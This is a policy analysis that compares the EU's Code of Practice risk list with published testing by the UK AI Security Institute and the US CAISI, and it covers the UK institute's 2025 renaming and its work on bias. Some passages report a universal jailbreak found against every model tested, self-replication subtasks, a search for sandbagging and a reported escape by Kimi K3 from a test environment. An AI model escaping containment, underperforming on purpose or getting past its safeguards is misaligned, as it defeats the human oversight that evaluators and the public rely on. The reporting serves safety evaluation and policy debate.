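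- **Cyber misuse:** the use of AI to carry out or support attacks on computer systems.
- **Dual-use science:** scientific abilities that can also serve harmful ends, including work with chemical and biological agents.
- **Criminal misuse:** help with other crimes, such as embezzlement.
- **Autonomous systems:** models that escape control or do harm without meaningful human oversight.
- **Societal resilience:** dangers that arise as businesses, public services and households come to depend on AI.
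- **Human influence:** manipulation, deception, emotional attachment and influence that people do not notice.

UK AISI studies the six in different ways. For criminal misuse, it worked with other government departments to write requests for help with crimes, then reworded them to make a larger set. One was a request for a way to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. AISI put the requests to a range of models, and a language model sorted the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. The agenda describes this method but gives no scores. AISI acknowledges that the test used only text and single requests, so it would miss a user who gets a model to help by persisting over a long conversation.

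The work on societal resilience, new in 2025, relies on interviews, case studies and data about how people use AI. It includes possible effects on jobs, markets and health as subjects to monitor, but does not yet have a set of model tests for them. AISI studies human influence mainly through experiments in which people talk to a model, along with surveys.

### Cyber: from single tasks to a simulated network

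UK AISI published its main results in December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests on more than 30 frontier systems. In its cyber tests, models try to find and exploit weaknesses in code, and AISI ranks the tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9 percent of apprentice-level tasks. By the time of the report, the best models completed 50 percent on average. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which usually require at least ten years' experience.

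Individual tasks leave out much of the difficulty of a real attack, so AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out many steps in sequence. Models still struggled with these in the 2025 results.

By July 2026 some models could complete an entire cyber range. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were about to be released, with closed American models and GLM-5.2. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most cyber-capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two most successful closed models had completed it in six and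 seven of ten.

The gap was wider on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall but never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The American models ran without their system-level safeguards, such as separate filters, because the testers wanted to measure maximum capability. Members of the public would meet more resistance from those models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The simulated network also had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The finding is still useful to a regulator because it concerns a named model,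 came out a week after the model's release, and addresses a risk that the Code requires every signatory to assess.

### Chemistry and biology: what novices can do with a model

AISI tests scientific knowledge with two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. Specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 percent on the biology set. The best models scored about 1.6 times as high, or about 61 percent.

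A model that answers questions correctly may not be able to help a beginner in a laboratory. In a more direct test, people without a scientific background used either frontier models or only the internet to write instructions for viral recovery, a procedure for producing live virus. UK AISI reports that those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9.

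Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 does not multiply the chance of success by 4.7. If 20 of every 100 people in the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, or about 54 successes in 100. AISI's report does not give the success rates, so the gain in percentage points could be larger or smaller than in this example.

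A feasible protocol still has to be carried out in a laboratory. AISI says its internal studies show that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI's report gives no figures for these findings, though they would be the most relevant for judging the risk of a biological weapon.

AISI also measures how hard it is to get dangerous biological information out of a model that should refuse. It has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of malicious request, for every system it has tested. But getting past the safeguards took ten minutes of expert time for one system and more than seven hours for another, released six months later. AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection that some companies had added, and found that safeguards against other kinds of misuse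 were often weaker.

### Autonomy: the parts of self-replication

A model that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there would be hard to shut down. AISI separately tests the smaller abilities a model would need to do this, using a benchmark called RepliBench. The tasks include passing a bank-style identity check, buying computing power from a cloud company and keeping access to a machine once the model is running on it. On 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

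The models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves and persisting. A real escape would require them to succeed at each stage in turn, undetected, and the test tasks are simplified. At the time, UK AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

These scores measure capability. AISI also studied propensity by looking for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that a model had reasoned about doing badly on purpose. It found none, though it accepts that its monitors may have missed some cases. It also reported no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves.

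That finding covers models released up to October 2025. In August 2026, according to press reports that Khanna cites, Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and onto the open internet. A researcher attributed this to the model's pursuit of its goal by any available means, which requires neither a wish to survive nor a plan to copy itself.

### The two lists beside the European one

The table below compares the published work of both bodies with the Code's four specified risks and its main examples of other risks. The CAISI column covers work from June 2025, when the body took that name. "Nothing found" means that the evaluations, the Trends Report and the research agenda discussed above describe no completed test or study of the subject, although the agenda may list it as future work. A smaller paper or a confidential test may still exist.

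| Risk in the Code | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| **Specified risks** | | |
| CBRN | Tested, results published (biology safeguards, chemistry questions) | Tested, results published (biology and chemistry) |
| Loss of control | Nothing found | Tested, results published |
| Cyber offence | Tested, results published | Tested, results published |
| Harmful manipulation | Nothing found | Tested, results published (persuasion) |
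| **Examples of other risks** | | |
| Damage to critical sectors | Nothing found | Studied without testing models |
| Public mental health | Nothing found | Studied without testing models |
| Privacy and data protection | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Discrimination | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Free expression | Tested, results published (censorship in Chinese models) | Nothing found |
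| Democratic processes | Nothing found | Tested, results published (political knowledge) |
| Economic security | Nothing found | Nothing found (on the agenda) |
| Concentration of power | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Environment and non-human welfare | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| False content | Tested, results published (party narratives in Chinese models) | Tested, results published (accuracy of political claims) |
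| Illegal content, including child sexual abuse material | Nothing found | Nothing found (abuse material under exploration) |

AISI has published work on all four specified risks, though its CBRN results cover only chemistry and biology. CAISI has published work on two. Its hijacking tests are close to loss of control, but they involve a human attacker redirecting the model, while the Code's category concerns people losing the ability to direct or stop it. CAISI's tests of party narratives could arguably also count towards harmful manipulation. They appear under free expression and false content because CAISI measured what the models wrote, not how it affected readers.

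Some of AISI's entries also involve judgement. Its persuasion studies count as tests because researchers measured how people's views changed after talking to particular models. On mental health, the Trends Report mentions randomised trials, but the results it gives come from a survey and posts on an online forum. For critical sectors, AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed finance tools that AI agents can use, and found that a growing share let an agent carry out transactions. That is evidence of how people are deploying AI, but would not help a regulator compare two models.

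Privacy is a minor part of UK AISI's work. One planned experiment would measure how well a model can trick people into revealing personal information. AISI also says it prefers to focus on societal effects that follow closely from advances in capability, and sets aside "more diffuse economic or environmental effects", which helps explain why the lower rows are empty.

### Unpublished tests

Both bodies do more testing than they publish. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models. NIST's list of CAISI's publications up to about that date includes only a handful of evaluations of named models. Two of these were pre-release tests that CAISI's predecessor ran with AISI.

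Delays can come from indecision as well as secrecy. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that the center tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but that the results went unused for months because the Commerce Department's leadership could not decide what to do. The later joint report on Kimi K3 came out within days.

AISI is more open about its methods but discloses little about individual models. The Trends Report does not identify the systems behind its results, and AISI withholds details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse. Its agenda omits the methods for dual-use science. A European official can learn from these documents that frontier models in general have become better at biology, but not whether the model the AI Office is reviewing is one of the better ones.

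UK AISI shares findings privately with other governments. It says it prioritizes the United States and national security partners and has broader contact with other countries' AI institutes, so the EU's AI Office may see some unpublished results.

The unpublished work probably covers the same subjects in more depth and is less likely to fill the empty rows on discrimination or privacy, though nobody outside the two bodies can check this. CAISI's instructions emphasise security, and AISI says it withholds details to prevent misuse, which is a much greater concern with a pathogen protocol than with a test of hiring bias.

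## Four views of the gap

Few people dispute that the American and British bodies test for less than EU law covers, but people disagree about how much this matters and who should address it. The argument intensified in February 2025, when Britain renamed its institute, and again in March, when the third draft of the Code of Practice moved discrimination off the compulsory list of risks. There was a smaller dispute in June, when the United States renamed its institute.

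### Harms without a public examiner

Michael Birtwistle is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society. When ministers announced the AI Safety Institute's new name, he accepted that national security is an essential duty of any government and praised fast action on criminal misuse. But he said he was "deeply concerned" that the renamed institute's scope expressly excluded any work on bias, and he could not tell whether the government still planned to deal with such harms elsewhere. Say quotes his statement at length in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

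He based his case on harms that have already happened, pointing to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He also cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which treats harms from bias, discrimination and privacy violations as well established. And he noted that in 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had promised the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, adds that the institute had invited grant applications on such subjects. Meyer asked the government who might monitor bias from then on but had received no answer by publication.

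Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published the same month, allows that the merit of preventing bias "can be debated" but raises a different concern, malfunction. Security work focuses on attackers, but a model that helps to run an electricity grid or a water system can fail without one. The American group compared a focus on misuse alone to worrying about who is flying an aircraft and ignoring whether the aircraft is safe. AISI has partly answered this concern by continuing to test for autonomy and loss of control. CAISI has published nothing on loss of control, so the group's plea that the American institute keep studying technical faults as well as misuse has proved better founded than its fears about the British one.

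Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute (2025), feared that the security testing would be too lenient. Khlaaf noted AISI's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory and warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could clear models for military use before they were ready. Khlaaf proposed independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry, and did not mention discrimination in the statement. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact came closer to Birtwistle's position, calling the change a downgrade of ethical considerations. He warned that if a government turned away from the question of what data models are trained on, the most powerful internet platforms could be left to decide.

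Meyer thought Britain made the change to align itself with President Trump, and Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) gives much the same explanation. Both point out that Britain and the United States had just refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. They may be right about the motive, but a focus chosen for diplomatic reasons can still be sensible.

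The Ada Lovelace Institute has since widened its criticism. By July 2026 it credited AISI with world-class technical capacity, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). But it objected that AISI still depended on companies' cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action. It asked for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when it found harm. If the institute is right, adding a test for hiring bias to AISI's programme would achieve little by itself, because nobody would have to act on a bad result.

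### Tests that only a government can run

Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech because other programmes in his department were already dealing with them. In a written statement to Parliament, he said the new name better described priorities the team had always had. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, likewise said that it had focused on security "from the start".

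The case for this division is strongest where a test needs knowledge that governments keep secret. A set of questions about culturing a dangerous virus is itself hazardous, and some of the people best able to write it and judge the answers work in defence laboratories. A university group, by contrast, can test a model for hiring bias with a few hundred invented CVs and publish everything it did. If AISI's scientists spent a month testing for hiring bias, they would have a month less for the virus tests, which hardly anyone else could do.

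Supporters of this view also argue that existing law covers discrimination by AI. One witness told a UK Parliament committee that data protection law, the Human Rights Act and equality law apply to AI just as they do to older statistical methods. The witness saw AISI as complementing those laws by adding a deeper understanding of models.

But under discrimination law, a rejected job applicant can bring a claim against an employer only if she suspects that the software treated her differently, and her right to sue does not oblige the model's developer to check for bias in advance. The first programme Kyle named, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, supports the development of remedies for bias, which is different from examining each new frontier model.

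In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti agreed with Hogarth that the institute had always been concerned mainly with extreme risks, and concluded that renaming it "achieves little". Bhatti, who worked on digital policy at the Center for Data Innovation, would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using AI.

The American version of this view is more hostile to regulation. Kyle argued that someone else in government was handling bias. Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the change as freeing innovators from censorship and regulation, and the U.S. Department of Commerce instructed CAISI to guard against "burdensome" foreign rules. A European official could accept everything Kyle wrote and still run a broad programme of tests in Brussels. Someone who shared Lutnick's position would have a reason to oppose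 that programme if American companies had to bear its cost.

Reactions to the American renaming were mixed. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson was concerned about whether the center would have enough money and authority. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, saw the emphasis move from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. A month later Carvao described a deeper shift, away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and global competition. Carson and Carvao could both be right, since the center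 could keep its evaluators and their methods while the government changed its reasons for employing them.

### Lists that mostly match

AISI has published work on all four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess, so a reader who compares its work only with this compulsory part of the EU list may see little gap. The resemblance is partly deliberate. The experts who chaired the drafting, including Matthias Samwald and Bengio, set out their principles in the European Commission's third draft. One was "taking into account international approaches", as Article 56 of the AI Act requires, and their examples included standards or metrics that AI safety institutes had developed.

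*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the four specified risks a "mandatory floor". This is the best argument that the gap is small, because beyond those four risks the difference between Britain and the EU depends on what each company decides to add.

The same subjects recur outside Britain and the EU. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, uses risk categories that largely match those in companies' own safety policies, new laws in California and New York, and the EU Code. Its list is not designed to cover structural risks, which arise as AI reshapes institutions and incentives, but the paper does not oppose auditing them. The overlap is useful to companies because they could show the same cyber and biology results to officials in London, Sacramento and Brussels. It describes CAISI's work less well, since CAISI has published work on only two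 of the four specified risks.

Critics reply that lists copied from the same source are bound to agree. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, observed that the third draft drew largely on what companies were already doing. *GPAI Code of Practice*, by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the consultations, makes the same complaint about the final text, which it says was modelled on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from rights groups and researchers, said that all but one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in any meaningful way. If so, the agreement between the lists shows which risks developers were already prepared to test for, but is little evidence of how serious the other risks are.

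The phrase "international approaches" can also refer to a longer list. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) traces recital 110 almost entirely to the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Caroli helped write the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer. Under the Hiroshima code, developers should attend to bias, discrimination and privacy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, therefore called the draft an "outlier at global level" in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). A defender of the drafters could answer that the Hiroshima code only names subjects for attention, while the safety institutes had built tests that a company could run.

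### Faults in the EU's own scheme

Other critics fault Brussels. Some think the Code demoted fundamental rights, and others think it has companies assess things that nobody can define or measure.

The politicians who had negotiated the AI Act were among the first group. In a March 2025 letter published by Fortune (2025), current and former lawmakers warned Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, that if testing for such risks became voluntary, providers that "adopt more extreme political positions" could distort European elections. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators and the letter's first signatory, told Fortune that the political climate might have contributed to the weaker text. "Fundamental rights and democracy are not voluntary," Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the Parliament, wrote in a post quoted in Dutch News' *MEPs warn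 Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025).

The critics' legal argument concerns the phrase "high-impact capabilities", which the Act uses to identify the models that carry extra duties. CDT objects that the drafters then used it again to decide which risks count, excluding any harm that doesn't come from whatever makes the model advanced. In the lawmakers' view, once a model is in the class, its risks to rights and society are already significant, because of the model's reach or the risks' foreseeable effects, and need no further narrowing. Recital 110 gives the critics some support, but they have to read the words "specific to" in Article 3(65) very loosely.

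They also argue that discrimination can pass the strict test. CDT cites research on African American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against it. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), reviewed a wider range of studies and found mixed evidence. Training on human or AI feedback can reduce some explicit biases in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. The three authors still conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, largely because people use the most advanced models for more purposes and trust them more. A provider that insists on the strict reading could reject this as an argument about reach. Hacker and colleagues see only "a narrow road" to counting invented facts as a systemic risk, since models make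 fewer of them as they improve.

The drafters' defence resembled Kyle's. They wrote in the third draft that the risks they had made optional were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT reviewed those laws and found each inadequate.

| Law | CDT's objection |
|---|---|
| AI Act, rules on systems | A product built on a frontier model may fall into no regulated category. If it counts as high-risk, its maker need only manage risks that the product's own design or technical information can reduce. |
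| General Data Protection Regulation | Whether the law applies to a given model depends on a case-by-case assessment, and providers decide for themselves which safeguards they need. |
| Digital Services Act | The duty to assess risks to rights covers only platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly users in the EU. |
| Digital Markets Act | It covers only designated "gatekeepers" and requires no assessment of risks to fundamental rights. |

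CDT's first objection concerned EU law, but it would also apply to the British division of labour. General laws mostly bind the firm that uses a model, but the fault may lie in a part that only the developer can change. Marcus compared a general-purpose model to a car engine, which regulators hold to its own standard instead of certifying every vehicle that contains it. CDT also noticed that the third draft asked outside assessors to examine only the risks a provider had identified, so nobody was responsible for looking for risks the provider had missed.

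The final Code of July 2025 divided this camp. ALLAI was pleased that it "no longer treats fundamental rights risks as secondary", since the drafters had dropped the labels "selected" and "other". That reading is generous, because four risks are compulsory and the rest depend on the provider's own analysis. ALLAI's main remaining complaint was that commercial companies would decide how much systemic risk is acceptable. The human rights organisation WITNESS found the text more balanced than the drafts but thought it still put the private sector's interests first.

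Benifei and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the Parliament, welcomed the Code as a compromise, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Benifei and McNamara welcome “first level of protection”*. But they also joined colleagues in complaining of late cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk assessment, Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The lawmakers added that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while nobody had consulted the Parliament on the changes.

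Trade associations objected mainly to the procedural burden. Ten signed *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), which calls the draft needlessly complex and says parts of it go beyond the AI Act. Their examples were the compulsory use of third parties in risk assessment, reporting requirements, copyright measures and unclear effects on companies that build on the models. They did not mention privacy or discrimination. When the final text appeared, CCIA Europe, one of the ten, said in *AI Act* (2025) that the text still placed "a disproportionate burden" on providers.

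Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models, made the most specific complaint about measurement. In *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft, the company argued that persuasion and manipulation depend too much on context to evaluate in a model alone. It considered discrimination a better-grounded concern but doubted that testers could tie it to measurable features of a model outside a particular use. It still did not want regulators to ignore everyday harms. It thought the greatest danger came from careless commercial use on a huge scale, for example when several public services rely on the same model and its biases add up.

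By the third draft, Hugging Face was criticising the compulsory list. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) considered only one of the four specified risks, cyber offence, concrete enough to measure and reduce. It wanted the other three moved to the optional list, at least until the next review. It complained that developers could decide for themselves what counted as "harmful" and as "manipulation", and it described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

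AISI's later results on virus protocols and self-replication, and the reported escape of Kimi K3 from a test environment, have weakened parts of that criticism, but the objection about manipulation is harder to dismiss.

Theodoros Karathanasis, a legal scholar, traced the vagueness to the Act itself. The abstract of Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* singles out the overlapping terms "high-impact" and "significant impact" in the definition of systemic risk. Karathanasis asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. Hugging Face worried that small developers could not prove they had done enough, but unclear terms might also let a large developer do very little.

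### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about priorities, which evidence won't settle, but each side also makes claims that could turn out to be false. For example, Birtwistle and Hogarth gave incompatible accounts of whether AISI's work narrowed in 2025 or its new name described what the staff were already doing.

Hugging Face's doubts raise the question of whether anyone can measure manipulation or harm to rights in a model separately from the product and its users. If nobody can, it makes little sense to criticise AISI for not testing for discrimination, and a longer compulsory EU list would produce paperwork but little knowledge. If a sound test exists, there is less reason to leave rights risks to each provider's judgement.

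People who think the gap is small also assume that the results of tests in English hold for the other languages Europeans use with the same models.

Kyle's division of labour works only if somebody else does the remaining tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 questions from existing benchmarks with the EU's systemic-risk framework and found that they concentrated heavily on bias and invented facts, with none on critical autonomous capabilities. This is somewhat encouraging, because it is nearly the reverse of AISI's priorities, as one would expect if outsiders were covering what governments leave out. But a single benchmark, a set of questions about social stereotypes called BBQ, accounted for 96.4 percent of the bias testing. The existence of a benchmark also does not mean that anyone independent of the developer runs it on each new model before its public release.

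## Did the 2025 renaming narrow the UK institute's work?

Michael Birtwistle feared that the new name would end AISI's work on bias, while Ian Hogarth said the institute had focused on security from the start. The record partly supports both. The founding paper of November 2023 promised tests for bias and discrimination, and ministers ruled them out in February 2025. But by then AISI had published no such tests for a year, and its other research on how models affect people has grown under the new name.

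### The plan of November 2023

In the founding paper, the UK government said the institute's early evaluations would probably cover misuse by malicious people, the strength of safeguards, loss of control, and "societal impacts". The last of these included psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs and reasoning, effects on democracy and on trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination. The government also suggested that the institute might develop techniques for finding bias in training data, and stated that "both AI safety and security are in scope."

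The plan was loosely worded. The government thought some of the societal tests might have to wait until after a model's release, when usage data and incident reports would be available. It also wrote that the institute would concentrate on research that universities and companies could not or did not do. Kyle could have cited that line in 2025 to support his argument that AISI should leave bias to others, provided that others were doing the work.

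The institute changed its description of societal impacts within three months. In February 2024, it still listed them as one of four areas for testing before release (AI Safety Institute, 2024), but said the team would study how talking to advanced systems affects people and what people use these systems for at home and at work. The new description did not mention bias, privacy or democracy.

### What ministers wrote in February 2025

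The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release of 14 February 2025, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A few paragraphs later, Kyle promises that the institute's work "won't change". These statements are hard to reconcile, since both can be true only if AISI had already stopped working on bias.

Ten days later, Kyle took roughly that position, repeating in his letter to the committee chair that the institute would not focus on bias (Kyle, 2025). He was softer in his statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), where he wrote that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Under that wording, the team could still run an occasional test for bias, which the press release and the letter discouraged.

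Kyle also told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always" had. That is wrong about the first few months, and so is Hogarth's "from the start". The founding plan listed societal impacts as one of four areas of work, and the February 2024 paper included bias as one of three case studies. Hogarth's description fits better from the spring of 2024. AISI's first technical results, published that May, covered cyber, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards.

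Ruling out bias removed two items named in the 2023 evaluation plan, but ruling out freedom of speech removed nothing, because the plan had not mentioned it. Ruling out the two together makes more sense as a political message than as a change to a research programme, which fits Meyer's view that Britain was aligning itself with President Trump.

Loss of control remained part of the institute's work after the renaming. In both the letter and the statement, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He also told AISI to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. The founding paper had already covered open-source systems, so this was mostly a change of emphasis.

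### The bias tests that AISI published

AISI prepared two experiments on bias for the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and described them in the February 2024 paper. In one, it repeated a study by Bianchi and colleagues (2023), who had found that image generators reproduce and amplify stereotypes. AISI gave the same prompts to a wider range of newer models and took the first 12 images from each. The pictures were better but the stereotypes remained. In some cases the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

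AISI designed the other experiment itself. Researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. A language model, acting as the teenager's friend, recommended a career. AISI chose careers because they differ in pay, so the effect of the bias can be measured in money.

For a teenager who liked French and history, one model recommended the following:

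| Parents | Diplomat | Historian |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 93% | 4% |
| Less affluent | 13% | 74% |

The difference is very large, but AISI warned that the summit demonstrations were not meant as robust research. It did not name the model, and it gave figures for only this one profile. Still, the experiment shows that a government laboratory could build a plausible test of bias in the few months before the summit. It also tested for bias by social class, which is not a protected characteristic under Britain's Equality Act, so a teenager whom a chatbot steers away from diplomacy because of her parents' jobs would have no claim under the Act on that ground.

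AISI said it would build on this work by making such tests more realistic, and would look particularly at "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. Its later work on people has focused on these impacts.

### Counting the posts

AISI labels most of its blog posts by category, which allows a rough count of its output. The table below counts each post once, under AISI's own label, and separates posts dated before and after 14 February 2025. Posts up to 20 April 2026 come from a feed of the AI Security Institute's *AISI Blog*, and later ones, up to 26 October 2026, come from the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

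| Category | Before the renaming | After |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 21 | 20 |
| Red Team | 1 | 12 |
| Science of Evaluations | 2 | 6 |
| Engineering | 0 | 6 |
| Cyber & Autonomous Systems | 1 | 5 |
| Control | 0 | 4 |
| Human Influence | 1 | 4 |
| Societal Resilience | 0 | 4 |
| Safety Cases | 3 | 0 |
| Chem-Bio | 0 | 2 |
| Model Transparency | 0 | 2 |
| Strategic Awareness | 0 | 1 |
| Analysis | 0 | 1 |
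| No category shown | 0 | 8 |
| **Total** | **29** | **75** |

The earlier period lasted about 17 months and the later one about 20, so AISI has been publishing roughly twice as fast. At least four of the eight posts without a category are about cyber capabilities.

Early on, AISI labelled almost everything "Organisation", including test results. Excluding that category leaves 8 posts from before the renaming and 55 from after it. The Human Influence and Societal Resilience categories together account for 1 of the 8 earlier posts (13%) and 8 of the 55 later ones (15%). One more such post in the earlier period would have roughly doubled the share, so these figures cannot establish a trend. But AISI did not stop studying effects on people when its name changed. Four posts since the renaming concern how models influence people: two from 2025 on persuasion and on voters' use of chatbots, and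 two from 2026 on flattery and on whether models disclose that they are AI.

No post since the renaming mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary. This is weaker evidence of narrowing than it seems, because a search of titles and summaries would also have missed the 2023 tests. AISI described those in a post labelled "Organisation", and its summary did not mention bias.

The count also misses some papers. An index of publications and related posts from the AI Security Institute (AISI) has entries from at least 43 dates between the renaming and June 2026, compared with six before it, and some of those dates match no blog post. The index has no category for bias or fairness, and neither AISI's research agenda nor its Trends Report describes a bias test, so AISI has probably not published one since February 2024.

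### New teams and old subjects

The criminal misuse team is the clearest addition. The UK government announced it in the February 2025 press release as a joint effort with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and listed child sexual abuse images as one of its subjects. Almost five months later, *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), still carried an advertisement for someone to lead the work. AISI explained its approach to abuse images in December 2025, and in February 2026 it published a method for measuring how much text-based models help with three kinds of fraud and cybercrime.

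Crime was not a new subject, though. The founding plan mentioned cyber-criminality, and an undated job advert from the AI Safety Institute, under its old name, listed help with criminal activities first among the Societal Impacts team's core topics. The others were damage to trust in information, harm to psychological wellbeing, and malicious social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up secrets or money. *Research Engineer*, an advert open in June 2026, lists almost the same four topics for a team with the same name. Neither list includes bias. For this team at least, the renaming seems to have changed very little.

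AISI also announced a Societal Resilience team in July 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* gave it four priorities:

- **Critical overreliance:** essential services, such as energy grids, that depend too heavily on AI.
- **Emotional dependence:** people who become attached to AI companions, especially the young and the vulnerable.
- **Fraud and crime:** more convincing scams on a larger scale.
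- **Financial instability:** AI agents whose connected decisions make markets more volatile.

The team also wanted to monitor AI's effects on information and jobs, and its use in education, healthcare and justice. Neither list includes bias, although a researcher studying AI in courts or hospitals would find it hard to avoid.

These priorities grew out of the institute's earlier work. In October 2024 AISI invited applications for systemic safety grants, and the guidance for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), already included overreliance on AI. AISI announced 20 awards in April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming. A version of the AI Safety Institute's research page from around the time of the renaming also mentioned societal resilience.

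Ministers have tended to describe the institute's work as narrower than it is, which makes the renaming seem to have cut much more than it did. In October 2025, Lloyd told the House of Lords that the institute's research covered serious risks including cyber, chemical and biological dangers, criminal misuse and autonomous systems (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). But four weeks earlier, the institute had published a study of how voters use chatbots to inform themselves.

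### What became of the government's work on bias

Kyle had named two programmes as dealing with bias. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition. The other was his department's work on AI assurance, which covers methods for checking that AI systems are trustworthy.

Kyle wrote that initiatives such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge were addressing bias. That was true, but the Challenge was almost over. It had closed to applicants in December 2023, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023). Innovate UK's *Applicant Briefing Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023) required projects to finish by 31 March 2025, five weeks after the date of Kyle's letter.

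The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge*, published on 3 December 2025, reports the results of four projects that shared a little over £465,000. That is less than 1 percent of AISI's annual spending, going by the Associated Press comparison of the British and American budgets.

Three of the four projects examined specialised systems:

- **Education.** The Open University found varying levels of gender and disability bias in software that predicts how students will do.
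- **Healthcare.** King's College London studied a model for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital patients. It performed worse for people with short medical records, and women were underrepresented in its training data.
- **Finance.** The Alan Turing Institute tested a model that judges whether financial news is positive or negative. It found no significant gap between texts about the Global North and the Global South, but it did find inconsistent performance on real news.

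The department concluded that all four projects had detected some bias. For the finance project that is a generous reading.

The fourth project, on recruitment, was the closest to work AISI might have done. Coefficient Systems, a software company, worked with the consultancy Bays Consulting to test how nine language models ranked nearly identical CVs with different names. They found racial and gender bias that varied with the job. One model tended to favour women for a human resources post and men for a software engineering post.

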